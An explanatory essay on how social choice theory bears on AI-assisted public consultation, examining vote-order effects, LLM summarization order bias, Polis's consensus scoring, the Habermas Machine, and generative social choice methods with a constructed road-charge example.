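The order of votes can even override a unanimous view. In an example that List adapts from Pettit, a government of three members considers spending more on education, health care and defence. Each member supports a different two of these increases. They all agree that making all three would require higher taxes, which they all oppose. If they vote on taxes first, they reject a tax rise, increase spending on education and health care, and then must reject the increase for defence. If they vote on taxes last, all three increases have already passed, so the government must raise taxes against every member's wishes.

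Nehring and colleagues prove that this can happen only if the agenda has a contradictory set of at least four propositions that becomes consistent when any one of them is removed. In a set of three, it takes two earlier majority decisions to force the third. Any two majorities overlap, so at least one person voted for both decisions and must accept what follows from them. The road charge therefore can't be affected in this way if the linking rule isn't up for a vote.

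The protection disappears if the city also puts the linking rule on the agenda. Suppose it decides *p*, *q* and *r* before voting on the rule. It accepts *p* and *q* and rejects *r*, since nothing yet connects them. These three decisions contradict the linking rule, so the city must reject the rule even though all million citizens accept it. A report based on this sequence would wrongly say that residents don't think a serious problem and an effective remedy are enough to justify the charge.

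Someone who wants to exploit the order must know roughly how people will vote on each proposition, which they could learn from an opinion poll. In the three-member government, a supporter of defence spending would ask for the tax vote to come last. An opponent would ask for the tax vote to come first and the defence vote to come after those on the other two increases.

Fixing the order in advance stops this, but people can still gain by voting dishonestly. Suppose the order is taxes, education, health care, defence. The member who wants more for health care and defence but cares most about defence can vote against the health care increase so that it fails and leaves room for defence. List proves that no individual can gain from a false answer if the order makes no difference and extra support never turns acceptance into rejection.

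He also notes that the subject may suggest an order, because some propositions are weightier than others. In the constructed city, taking reasons before conclusions leads to a road charge that most people oppose, so a city that uses this order needs a better argument for it than that it seems natural.

### Reading comments in batches

Software also has to deal with order when it summarizes more text than a language model can take in at once. *BooookScore* (2023), a study of summarizing whole books, describes two methods. In hierarchical merging, the model summarizes each chunk of text separately, then merges the summaries until only one is left. In incremental updating, it summarizes the first chunk, then revises that summary with each further chunk, compressing it whenever it gets too long. *BookAsSumQA* (2025) used the same two methods for books longer than a model's input limit.

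Incremental updating resembles List's model in that an earlier result replaces the evidence behind it, and whoever sets the order may influence the outcome. *Chow-Liu Ordering for Long-Context Reasoning in Chain-of-Agents* (2026) writes incremental updating as *Mᵢ* = *F*(*Mᵢ*₋₁, *xᵢ*), where *Mᵢ* is the summary after chunk *i*, *xᵢ* is that chunk and *F* is the model's update. The final answer depends only on the last summary, so anything the model dropped earlier can't affect it.

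Software comes closest to priority to the past when it works through topics rather than batches of people. Suppose a program drafts a report one theme at a time and is instructed to stay consistent with the sections it has already written. If it covers congestion, then whether a charge would work, and then the charge itself, it follows priority to the past almost exactly, and it might report to the council that residents support the charge. If it starts with the charge, it might instead report that residents doubt the charge would work.

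But incremental updating goes through citizens' comments in sequence, while List's model goes through propositions. In List's model, the group has everyone's opinion on each proposition when it votes, and order matters because the majorities conflict. In incremental updating, order matters because the summary loses information, so it can change the result even when the majorities are consistent, which can't happen in List's model under majority voting. If the running summary kept an exact count of how many citizens hold each possible judgment set, it would end with the same counts in any order. That takes only four numbers for the road charge, but it soon becomes impractical with more premises.

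A language model also doesn't have to stay consistent with what it wrote earlier. Evidence on this comes mostly from systems that keep notes on tasks they have completed, so it applies only indirectly to citizens' comments. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), notes that a model updated gradually were less useful than notes it wrote after seeing all the same material at once. The study suggests that early generalizations anchor later rewrites, which would be a loose form of priority to the past.

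Other experiments found the opposite tendency. In *Is One Score Enough?* (2026), a system with limited space for notes overwrote useful rules about earlier subjects when it moved on to new ones. *The Past Is Prologue* (2026) shuffled the order of training tasks and found that the final notes of two systems led to noticeably different results on the same programming test. Order can therefore matter a great deal, but it is hard to predict whether the first or the last contributors will benefit. Unlike a running summary, List's rule at least guarantees a consistent result.

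Hierarchical merging has no running summary, but its result can still depend on how software divides people into batches, much as an election result can depend on district boundaries. Suppose the software splits the city's comments into 100 batches of 10,000, and 51 batches each contain 5,100 supporters of the charge. Those 51 batches would hold 260,100 of the 300,000 supporters. If each batch summary recorded only the majority view, most summaries would favour a charge that 70% of citizens oppose. Sorting comments by postcode could produce such clusters, though real summaries usually record more than the majority view. Random batches would almost certainly prevent the reversal, since the share of supporters in each would typically be within half a percentage point of 30%.

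The order of texts can also matter when a model reads them all at once. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash summarize 40 sets of three news articles about abortion (one supportive, one neutral and one opposed) in all six possible orders. The summaries were closer in meaning to whichever article came first. Position explained only about 4% to 7% of the variation in similarity, though, and two other measures showed no significant effect. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) used far more texts, which were also shorter, and found no consistent advantage for any position when two models summarized 500 or 1,000 comments at once.

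Splitting up the text doesn't reliably solve the problem. *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (Wan, Vig and colleagues, 2024) found that both hierarchical merging and incremental updating made summaries less faithful to their sources. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) reports more success with 50 European Parliament debates. When models summarized a whole debate at once, they tended to represent people who spoke in the middle less accurately, and telling them to give all speakers equal attention made no significant difference. Summarizing each speech separately under fixed headings, such as the speaker's position and proposals, and then combining the results by heading reduced the bias in all five models. Cunningham and colleagues think it helps to divide a text along meaningful lines rather than at arbitrary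 points. For a consultation, that would mean keeping each person's comment whole until the model has recorded what that person thinks.

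## What do tools that collect votes on participants' statements give up?

In Polis, participants vote on one another's statements. The program analyses only the votes, so it can't misread what people write. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) point out in *Polis*, the developers' own account of the system, that it worked in Chinese without any changes. Its best-known use was a 2015 consultation in Taiwan on how to regulate Uber.

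*It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 voters each. The median conversation had 332 participants and 128 statements. The largest, run by the German left-wing movement Aufstehen, collected over two million votes from about 33,500 participants, still far fewer people than in a city of a million.

### From votes to a map

1. Writing. Participants can submit statements of up to 140 characters, and others can respond only by voting. Polis assumes that authors agree with what they submit. This may not always be true. Gelauff predicted authors' views from their other votes, and for 18.5% of the statements with enough data, the prediction was that the author disagreed.

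2. Voting. People see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass, which the program records as 1, −1 or 0.

3. Routing. The program draws each person's next statement at random, but with unequal odds. It favours statements that are new, that people agree with, that few people pass on, and that help to tell opinions apart. Agreement matters a lot here. After ten votes, a statement that everyone agreed with is 121 times as likely to come up as an otherwise similar one that everyone disagreed with. (Gelauff found that a bug gave all statements equal odds from March 2025 to July 2026.)

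4. Filling the gaps. Few people vote on everything. According to Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022), in *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, participants in the Uber conversation voted on about 11 of 197 statements on average, or roughly 5%. Polis replaces each missing vote with the average of the votes that the statement did receive. It also drops anyone who voted fewer than seven times.

5. Mapping. A standard statistical method, principal components analysis, finds the two directions in which the votes vary most and gives each person a place on a flat map. People who vote alike end up close together.

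6. Grouping. A clustering program divides the map into two, three, four or five groups and keeps the number that gives the most compact and separate ones. It can't report that everyone belongs to a single group.

7. Ranking. Polis lists the statements that have support across all groups, and those that members of one group are much more likely to agree with than everyone else.

The map can leave out much of the variation in participants' votes. In the Uber conversation, its two directions captured 22% and about 6% of that variation. Grossi (2026) objects in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* that filling in missing votes attributes attitudes to people who never expressed them. He adds that the clustering method may put some people in a group whose centre is far from their own views, and that other methods are designed to treat individuals more fairly.

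### Ranking by support across groups

The score that Polis uses to find common ground is called group-informed consensus. For each group, the program estimates the probability that a member agrees with the statement:

(1 + number of agreements) / (2 + number of votes)

It then multiplies the results for all groups together. The added 1 and 2 make a group's estimate one half before anyone in it has voted, and they have little effect once many people have.

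Suppose that 1,000 people vote on two statements, and Polis has found a group of 700 and a group of 300.

| Statement | Agree, group of 700 | Agree, group of 300 | Agree overall | Group-informed consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run more night buses | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.36 |
| Widen the ring road | 80% | 40% | 68% | 0.32 |

The ring road has more supporters, but the night buses get the higher score because the smaller group likes them better. Small and colleagues want the score to protect against the "tyranny of the majority". *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), a project to align a language model with public input, ranked the public's statements by this score and kept the top ones, up to a limit of 95 different ideas.

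The ranking also depends on how many groups Polis finds. Suppose the 700 split into two groups of 350, and everyone in one group supports the ring road but 60% in the other do. Support for the buses is 60% in all three groups. The buses now score 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216 and the ring road 1 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the ring road now ranks above the buses, even though nobody has changed their vote on either statement.

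This is a practical problem because Polis starts each new calculation from the result of the last one as votes come in, so the number of groups depends partly on earlier results. Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone and got a different number in 42 of 112 conversations, usually a higher one. He doesn't claim that his numbers are better, but they show that the published votes aren't enough to reproduce the published groups. Grossi is wary of using language models for this kind of work because nobody can in practice repeat their computations, but outsiders can't always repeat Polis's results either, even though Polis is much simpler.

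### Which conditions does Polis meet?

Polis treats each statement as a separate piece of text, so nothing checks that the leading statements fit together. In the constructed city, majorities accept both premises for the road charge but reject the charge itself. Suppose Polis finds two groups that differ over something else, such as public spending, and each has the same mix of views on the charge as the whole city. The scores are then:

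- "The city should not introduce the charge": 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49
- "Congestion is serious": 0.66 × 0.66 ≈ 0.44
- "A charge would reduce congestion": 0.64 × 0.64 ≈ 0.41

All three statements could appear at the top of the list of common ground, and together they contradict the rule that everyone accepts. If Polis instead groups participants into the three camps, each statement has a camp in which nobody agrees with it, so all three scores fall almost to zero. This removes the contradiction from the list, along with the topic of the charge. The council would have to look at the separate lists for each group, which would explain the disagreement quite well.

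Polis gives up completeness by design, since it highlights some statements and takes no collective position on the others. Participants' votes are also incomplete, which makes contradictions hard to investigate. If each of 2,000 people votes on a random 5% of the statements, only about five will vote on any given pair, and probably nobody will vote on both premises and the conclusion. An analyst then can't tell from the votes whether the people who think congestion is serious are the same ones who think a charge would work.

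Independence can fail even though each statement gets its own score, because the groups come from votes on all the statements. Votes about public spending can therefore change the score of a statement about buses, and so can adding new statements. Small, Vendrov and colleagues (2023) warn in *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* that an issue with many near-identical statements gets more weight in the map, and that people could exploit this to entrench a divisive issue.

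Weighting by groups preserves anonymity in the strict sense. If two people exchange their complete voting records, they also exchange places on the map, and every score stays the same. But the formula gives up counting each vote on a statement equally. In the two-group example, one more supporter of the ring road in the group of 300 raises its score by about 0.0026, while one more in the group of 700 raises it by about 0.0006, less than a quarter as much.

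A good reason to accept some inequality of this kind is that it can keep a large minority from being left out. Halpern and colleagues describe a public in which 51% agree with one set of statements and 49% with another, so a list of the most popular statements would represent only the 51%. But people don't choose their group in Polis, and they can't know in advance how much weight their group will give them.

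The software as a whole doesn't satisfy even strict anonymity, because the result can depend on when people arrive. Small and colleagues acknowledge that early participants miss later statements unless they come back, and that early statements collect more votes. If an early and a late participant swapped opinions, the software would collect votes on different parts of those opinions and could produce a different result.

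### A guarantee for large minorities

A tool can guarantee a place on the list to any group that is large enough, instead of discovering groups and weighting them. Halpern and colleagues treat choosing statements like electing a committee, with the statements as candidates. If *n* people vote and the list has *k* places, a group of *n*/*k* people is large enough to get one. With a million voters and ten places, that is 100,000 people.

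A list satisfies justified representation if, for every group of at least *n*/*k* people who all agree with some statement, at least one member agrees with a statement on the list. The condition covers every such group, so whether a list meets it doesn't depend on how participants are clustered.

Justified representation is a weak guarantee because it counts a whole group as represented if one member agrees with a statement on the list. In the constructed city, every citizen agrees that congestion is serious, that a charge would reduce it, or both, so a list of those two statements meets the condition. The list still meets it with a third statement, "The city should introduce the charge", which 70% of citizens reject. Stronger versions of the condition give larger groups more places on the list.

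The statements in such a list represent different people and may reasonably conflict, so the list can't break the theorems' consistency condition as a collective judgment can. But someone who reads the list as the public's opinion will draw the wrong conclusion about the charge.

Halpern and colleagues tested the idea on 13 sets of Polis data, choosing lists of five, seven and ten statements. They used software to predict the missing votes and removed statements that more than 60% of people approved, since those would make representation too easy. Lists of the most popular statements failed their test in 38% of cases. The test is stricter than necessary, so some of the lists that failed may still have been representative. Their own method, which used only 20 votes per person, passed in 83% of cases.

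Like Polis, that method uses earlier votes to decide which statements to show people, so early voters affect what later ones see. A tool could avoid this by fixing in advance who sees which statements, but Halpern and colleagues prove that guaranteeing justified representation would then be impractical in a large conversation. For some list lengths, the number of people required grows at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of statements.

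### Comparing the selection rules

*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compares several ways of choosing a short list of opinions. The data came from Remesh, a commercial platform where people write opinions and vote on a few of one another's. Americans had answered six questions about protests and the right to assemble. Each question had 105 to 307 participants and about as many opinions. Remesh had predicted the missing votes, and the researchers turned each prediction into a yes or a no.

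They tested these rules, along with random selection:

- Popularity: choose the opinions with the most approvals.
- Bridging: choose the opinions whose lowest approval rate in any political group is highest.
- Diversity: choose opinions that leave no other opinion too far from the nearest one on the list.
- Justified representation, and a balanced version in which each opinion has to stand for about the same number of people.
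- DiverseBJR, the researchers' own rule, which adds a preference for dissimilar opinions to the balanced version.

No rule was best at everything. Hafid and colleagues focused on the two controversial questions, where five randomly chosen opinions left more than 20% of participants without any they approved. For lists of two or three opinions, DiverseBJR typically left out the fewest people. Popularity did about as well as random selection or worse. Bridging did better than popularity and was best at finding opinions that all political groups approved, but it usually left out more people than the rules based on justified representation. On somewhat longer lists, the diversity rule sometimes did better than both ordinary and balanced justified representation.

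To check whether the predicted votes had distorted the results, the researchers used complete votes from 174 British groups of five people. The pattern was similar, except that popularity did best when the list had only one place. They couldn't test bridging on these votes because the public data didn't include people's politics.

This is decent evidence against listing the most popular opinions when people disagree, but it's weaker evidence about Polis. The study's bridging rule considers only the least favourable group and uses the political labels people chose for themselves, whereas Polis multiplies approval rates across groups it finds in the votes. Two controversial questions about protest are also a narrow basis for choosing a rule, and the study didn't ask participants whether they felt represented. Gelauff mentions a 2024 randomized trial by Venkat that did ask this, and participants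 felt better represented by a summary based on social choice theory than by the one from Polis.

### Is a computed pattern a consensus?

The leader of a Dutch civic association stopped using Polis after one experiment because he didn't recognize what it called consensus. He told the anthropologist Janet Connor that there were "no substantive connections between the statements". In *Computing consensus*, Connor (2026) argues that this is a problem with the whole approach. In her view, people reach consensus by talking to one another, and Polis's developers have redefined it as a pattern that a computer can find in votes. She warns of "illusions of consensus", in which a group believes it agrees but has agreed on nothing it could act on.

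The developers see the lack of discussion as a strength. Without replies, nobody can take a conversation off topic, and participants decide for themselves which issues matter instead of answering a fixed questionnaire. They can also cite the Uber case, where participants divided into supporters and opponents of Uber, yet both groups favoured liability insurance for drivers, and nearly everyone saw a chance to improve transport services. Face-to-face meetings followed, so the Polis result served as a starting point for talks rather than a replacement.

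Connor's objection is therefore weaker against a single statement that both sides support, because the participants do support it, however the program found it. The objection is much stronger against treating a list of such statements as the group's shared position, because nobody has considered or accepted the list as a whole.

Polis's developers avoided language software when they built the tool in 2012 because it handled short texts poorly. In 2023, they and researchers at the AI company Anthropic proposed using language models to sort statements by topic, write summaries, assist moderators, improve routing, find consensus and predict missing votes. They ran most of their pilot tests with Anthropic's model Claude on a 2018 conversation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, where about 2,000 of 65,000 residents had taken part.

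The model's stated probabilities matched how often people agreed, but the researchers firmly rejected using predictions to replace participants. When they had Claude cast its own votes on the statements, its votes were closer to those of the more progressive of the two groups.

When asked to write new statements likely to win consensus, Claude produced vague ones, such as "we all want a safe, supportive and thriving community". Connor compares these with the residents' own most popular statements, such as "We need a fiber option for internet", which 214 people supported and seven opposed. Residents made demands of the local government and internet companies, while Claude mostly wrote about what "we" should do. Nobody asked the residents to vote on Claude's statements, and Claude had worked from a summary that left out most of the detail. When a version with a larger input limit read all the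 comments at once, its summaries were more specific. The experiment is more than three years old, so it is weak evidence about what current models would write.

The six uses that Small and colleagues proposed do not include checking whether the leading statements are compatible. Embeddings, the lists of numbers that software commonly uses to compare the meanings of texts, would be little help with this, because Small and colleagues found that they were almost identical for a statement and its negation. A model that reads the statements themselves could probably detect that the three leading ones in the constructed city conflict, but someone would still have to decide which to drop.

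## What do systems that write consensus statements give up?

Polis participants vote on each statement separately, so the popular statements it lists can contradict one another. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine instead writes complete texts for people to vote on. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would agree.

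### From private opinions to a joint text

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested the system on groups of about five people. The members never talk to one another, and each deals privately with the software, much as parties to a dispute may each meet a mediator alone.

1. Opinions. Each person spends five minutes writing 10 to 200 words on a question such as "should we lower the voting age to 16?"

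2. Candidate texts. A language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 possible group statements. It learned the task from statements that earlier participants had rated highly.

3. Predicted rankings. A second, smaller model, called the reward model, predicts how each person would rank the 16 texts, given what that person wrote. It learned from earlier participants' rankings.

4. Simulated election. The software combines the predicted rankings by the Schulze method, which compares the texts in pairs. A text that beats every other wins. If the majorities form a cycle, the method looks at chains of victories, in which one text beats a second, the second beats a third, and so on. A chain is as strong as its narrowest victory, and the winner is a text whose chains to each rival are at least as strong as the rival's chains back.

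5. Real election. The software repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has several winners, which the participants rank themselves. (There were four, according to Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*.) The Schulze method picks one.

6. Critique and revision. Each person privately criticizes the winning text. The software writes new candidates with the critiques in view, the group votes again, and participants finally choose between the first winner and the revised one.

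### What the 2024 study found

The study's experiments had 5,734 British participants in total. To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each to act as mediator. The mediators weren't professionals, but they received some training and were promised a bonus for every statement their group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, in a comparison that left out the critiques. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. A separate panel of 155 people rated the machine's texts clearer and more informative. The panel's ratings didn't differ significantly on whether the texts summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority view.

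Critiques made the texts more popular. In the three main experiments, participants preferred the revised statement to the original between 64% and 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had worked on it, so the researchers showed another 245 people revisions written with and without the critiques. This group ranked the revisions that used the critiques higher.

Opinions also converged. The gap between the shares of a group on each side of an issue grew by about eight percentage points on average, and in one of the main experiments the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%. Opinions did not converge in 75 groups whose members only read one another's opinions. Relaxing universal domain relies on this kind of convergence, but the study measured agreement on one position per question, not on the reasons for it. The constructed city's residents could all come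 to oppose the road charge and still disagree about whether congestion is serious.

To see whether minorities influenced the texts, the researchers used embeddings to place every opinion and statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree". Minorities made up 29% of a divided group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. These weights should be read with caution because embeddings handle negation poorly, although people's places on the line had a correlation of 0.64 with the positions they reported. Chooi and colleagues also point out that an average over many groups doesn't protect the minority in any particular one.

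The last experiment was a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, representative of the British population by age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. It met online for an hour a week for three weeks, without expert witnesses, and discussed nine questions on topics earlier participants had rated as important. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for easier entry for asylum seekers rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change. The researchers checked whether groups had shifted towards the side favoured in the machine's texts, and found a slight tendency to do so, which could easily have been chance.

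### Voting on whole texts

People in this procedure rank texts, each of which may take a position on several linked propositions, instead of voting separately on whether congestion is serious. The system therefore gives up independence, because the winning text's position on congestion depends on what people think of everything else in it. In return, the winning text will be consistent if every candidate is.

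The voting rule does not ensure this. In the constructed city, 300,000 citizens accept *p* (congestion is serious), *q* (a charge would reduce it) and *r* (introduce the charge), 360,000 accept only *p*, and 340,000 accept only *q*. Suppose the generator writes four texts, and each citizen prefers texts that match more of her three judgments.

| Text | Matches for the 300,000 | Matches for the 360,000 | Matches for the 340,000 |
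|---|---|---|---|
| Accept *p*, *q* and *r* | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Accept only *p* | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Accept only *q* | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Accept *p* and *q*, reject *r* | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The last text contradicts the rule that everyone accepts, yet it is everyone's second choice. It beats the first text by 700,000 to 300,000, the second by 640,000 to 360,000 and the third by 660,000 to 340,000, so it wins under the Schulze method. Some readers would rank it lower for contradicting itself, but the contradiction is harder to notice in 126 words of prose than in a table. A reward model that has learned to predict people's rankings will penalize the contradiction only as much as people do.

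If the generator writes only the three consistent texts, the result depends on a different accident, the second choices of the charge's 300,000 supporters. Opponents of the charge will probably rank the text that supports it last, so the supporters decide which of the other two wins. The city's official view will be that congestion isn't serious if more than 160,000 of them put "accept only *q*" second, and that it is serious if fewer do.

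So the generator has much of an agenda setter's power. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, argue that systems like this one can give the language model a new form of agenda control, because nobody can see which aspects of people's opinions it elevated. The participants' vote is a limited check, since every text they see has already won an election based on predicted preferences. Their critiques are probably a better check, because a participant who spots a contradiction or an omission can point it out before the revision.

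Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), members of the same team, argue in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the system must generate texts, predict rankings and count votes fairly. The counting gives everyone equal weight, but the prediction may not, because a reward model could wrongly predict the rankings of people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words. Their votes would then go to the wrong text. When generating texts, the 2024 system prevented exact duplicates among the 16 candidates but had no other mechanism to make them diverse.

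The 2026 paper also proposes a way to reach larger groups. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, then look for agreement within clusters of ten tables, and finally across the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level. The team hasn't shown that this works, and it warns that optimizing for endorsement in a big group might produce short, bland texts.

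A million residents would need six levels instead of three, and the danger described earlier for batches of comments grows with every level. If each group of ten adopted the view of six of its members, a view held by 6⁶ = 46,656 residents, less than 5% of the city, could prevail at every level if those residents were placed in the right groups. As with batches, assigning residents to groups at random would practically rule this out.

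### A slate with a guarantee

A consensus statement has to represent everyone in a single text. *Generative Social Choice*, by Fish, Gölz and colleagues, instead uses a language model to write a slate of statements, so that people who disagree can each have their own. They first prove what a procedure could guarantee if the model answered certain requests perfectly, then measure how close a real model comes.

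The procedure makes two kinds of request, which they call queries:

- A discriminative query asks how strongly a particular person would agree with a particular statement.
- A generative query gives the model a set of people and a number *r*. It asks for the statement that *r* of them could agree with most strongly, going by the least enthusiastic of the *r*.

Suppose there are *n* people and the slate has *k* places. The procedure calls for the statement that *n*/*k* people could agree with most strongly, adds it to the slate, sets those people aside, and repeats this with everyone who remains. After *k* rounds, each statement represents an equal share of the public.

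The resulting slate satisfies balanced justified representation, a condition related to but stricter than the one Halpern and colleagues applied to Polis. Balanced justified representation means that no group of at least *n*/*k* people would all rate some other statement at, say, 5 or higher while all rating the statements that represent them below 5.

The proof is by contradiction. If such a group exists, there is a first round in which the procedure sets aside one of its members. The whole group is still waiting when that round begins, so the model could offer the statement they all rate at 5 or higher. A perfect model returns a statement at least as good, so everyone set aside in that round, including the group's member, rates their statement at 5 or higher. This contradicts the group's complaint.

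Whoever sets the length of the slate can decide whether a group is guaranteed a statement on it. With four places in the constructed city, 250,000 people are enough to claim one, so each of the three camps is guaranteed a statement that fits its views. With three places, it takes 333,334 people, so the 300,000 supporters of the charge lose that guarantee and the council might not read the case for the charge.

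A bigger obstacle is that the generative query has to cover everyone at once, and a million opinions won't fit into a prompt. Fish and colleagues prove that if each generative query covers at most an eighth of the people, the number of queries needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the population. But their worst cases are contrived, because they require almost any set of people to have a statement that its members like and nobody else does. If opinions have more structure (for instance, if they vary along a few dimensions and people like statements close to their own position), a random sample is enough. Its size grows roughly with the fourth power of the number of statements on the slate but doesn't depend on the size of the population.

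In the August 2024 pilot, 100 US residents described their views on abortion. The procedure used OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer its queries and turned these views into five statements. Three were clearly for abortion rights, one was against, and the fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but support for keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. A fresh sample of 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating. Of these 100 people, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

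That result is less impressive than it sounds because a much simpler method did nearly as well. When the researchers gave GPT-4o all the responses and asked it for five statements, 78 people gave those ratings. The procedure had a clearer advantage on the kind of complaint it was designed to prevent. Twenty people with the same complaint would have violated the condition. The largest such group the researchers found had five members for their own slate and nine for the simple one, although they could test each slate only against the statements on the other.

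The guarantee assumes that the model predicts every rating correctly and always finds the best possible statement. In the pilot, predicted ratings were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. Given two different ratings, the model put them in the right order 87% of the time. GPT-4o was also poor at working out which people could agree with one another, so the researchers used a clustering program for that. A 2025 follow-up by Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia extended the guarantees to queries that are only approximately right, and to slates with a limit on their total length. For high-stakes decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest a check that doesn't rely on predictions, in which participants would vote on the slate alongside their own statements. The organizers would adopt the slate only if none of those statements revealed a violation of the guarantee.

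### A veto in proportion to size

Some groups do need a single text. Chooi and colleagues argue that the Schulze method is the wrong way to choose one, because it lets even a slight majority override everyone else. Suppose a model writes 99 neutral texts, which voters regard as interchangeable, and one that insults a minority. The Schulze method chooses the insulting text if slightly more than half of the voters prefer it.

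They propose the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. A group with 30% of the people can block a text if its members all prefer more than 70% of the alternatives to that text. For a group with 60% of the people, the threshold is 40%. The core consists of the texts that no group can block. In the example, the minority prefers the other 99 texts to the insult, so it can block the insult if it makes up more than 1% of the voters.

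A model could write an unlimited number of texts, so "70% of the alternatives" needs a definition. Chooi and colleagues weight each text by how likely the generator is to produce it, and allow a small tolerance, *ε*. A group that makes up a share *t* of the people blocks a text if all its members prefer every text in some set to the blocked one, and the generator would produce a text from that set with a probability of more than 1 − *t* + *ε*.

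In principle, the software can find such a text by drawing a large number of texts from the generator, then repeatedly picking a person at random and removing the text that person likes least, until one text is left. The number of texts required grows roughly with 1/*ε*² and doesn't depend on how many people there are. The paper also proves that no method can use substantially fewer texts in the worst case.

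Unlike the guarantee for slates, this one needs no predictions if real people answer the questions. But that is unrealistic, because for a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% certainty, the formula in the proof calls for about 10,800 texts, and the first person would have to find her least favourite among all of them. To get the full guarantee, a model would have to answer for people, and the guarantee would then hold only for the preferences that the model predicted.

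The guarantee also depends heavily on the generator. Suppose that four out of five texts it would write about the constructed city favour the charge, and that supporters prefer all of these to any text against it. The supporters are 30% of the public and prefer 80% of the texts, so they can block every text that opposes the charge. The 70% who oppose the charge would need to prefer more than 30% of the texts, but only 20% of the texts oppose it. They can block the more extreme texts in favour, but not all of them. The surviving text therefore recommends a charge that most people reject, so a rule meant to protect minorities has let one overrule the majority. Chooi and colleagues accept that voters must find the distribution of texts broadly acceptable, and suggest generating texts from the points of view of randomly chosen voters. About 30% of the texts would then favour the charge in this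 example.

The experiments used only simulated people. For each of six political topics, a language model played 100 fictional Americans, wrote a statement for each and ranked all the statements as each person would. The researchers gave the voting rules only 20 of the voters and 20 of the statements. They then calculated the smallest tolerance at which each winning statement belonged to the core of the full population, with zero being ideal. On abortion, a veto-based rule averaged 0.0008, the Schulze method 0.011 and a simple count of first choices 0.087, which was worse than picking a statement at random. The Schulze method's failures were therefore small in practice, around one percentage point.

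On abortion, statements that a language model wrote as common ground did about as well as the Schulze winners or better, but this was not true on every topic. They did much worse when all the fictional voters were conservatives. Even when its prompt described the voters, the model's average was about ten times that of the veto-based rule.

### Choosing word by word

All of these methods apply a voting rule only to finished texts. Blair and Larson apply social choice while the text is being written. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. For each participant, they give a copy of the model that person's opinion and treat the probabilities it assigns as that person's preferences. All possible texts form a tree that branches at each token, and every participant has a score for every path through it.

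Their guarantee applies to a lottery over complete texts. The software chooses the odds that maximize the product of everyone's expected scores. This lottery is in the core, which here means that no group could take its proportional share of the probability, assign it to texts of its own choice, and make some members better off without making any worse off. In the constructed city, if each camp valued only the text that matched its views exactly, the odds would be 30%, 36% and 34%, the same as in the lottery described earlier, which publishes one random citizen's judgments.

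Blair and Larson have no guarantee for a single text. They search the tree for the text with the highest minimum score across participants. On three questions from the Habermas Machine's data, the texts they found did better by this measure than the Habermas Machine's statements. This is weak evidence, because the model that scored the texts had also guided the search, while a different model had written the Habermas Machine's statements.

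The approach assumes that the more likely a model imitating a person is to write a text, the more that person likes it. In data from 42 people who had each rated five statements about abortion, the correlation between the model's scores and the ratings was, in the paper's words, "still somewhat low", though it rose when the model saw more of what a person had written. The tree of possible texts is also too large to search in full, because even two options at each of 50 tokens produce about a quadrillion texts. The software has to narrow the options, and the guarantee covers only the texts that remain.

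### Is consensus the right aim?

Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, reports two objections to the goal itself. Volpe argues that optimizing for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in communicating with one another, which is what makes deliberation valuable. On Volpe's reading, Habermas never wanted deliberation steered towards consensus and saw consensus as a precondition for good discourse. Palomo Hernández argues that the choices of what to optimize, which data to train on and how to count votes each build in a view of what deliberation is for. Zaghouani concludes that endorsement isn't enough to show that a process is good, and that people must also be able to trace how a text used their contributions and to contest it.

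The Habermas Machine's developers reply that people can have common ground without agreeing. In the 2024 study, they suggest that people may endorse a text that doesn't fully match their view because they think the process behind it was fair. Tessler and colleagues add in 2026 that common ground consists of propositions people accept for the purposes of a conversation. A group statement could therefore take the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", and it should serve as a proposal for further discussion, not binding policy.

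This is a good answer to the objection that such a system has to hide disagreement. For the constructed city, it could write that most residents oppose the charge but for two opposite reasons, which would help the council more than any of the four texts in the table. It is a weaker answer to Palomo Hernández, because the software still selects texts by how much people endorse them. An accurate account of a dispute is chosen only if people like it better than a text that glosses over it.

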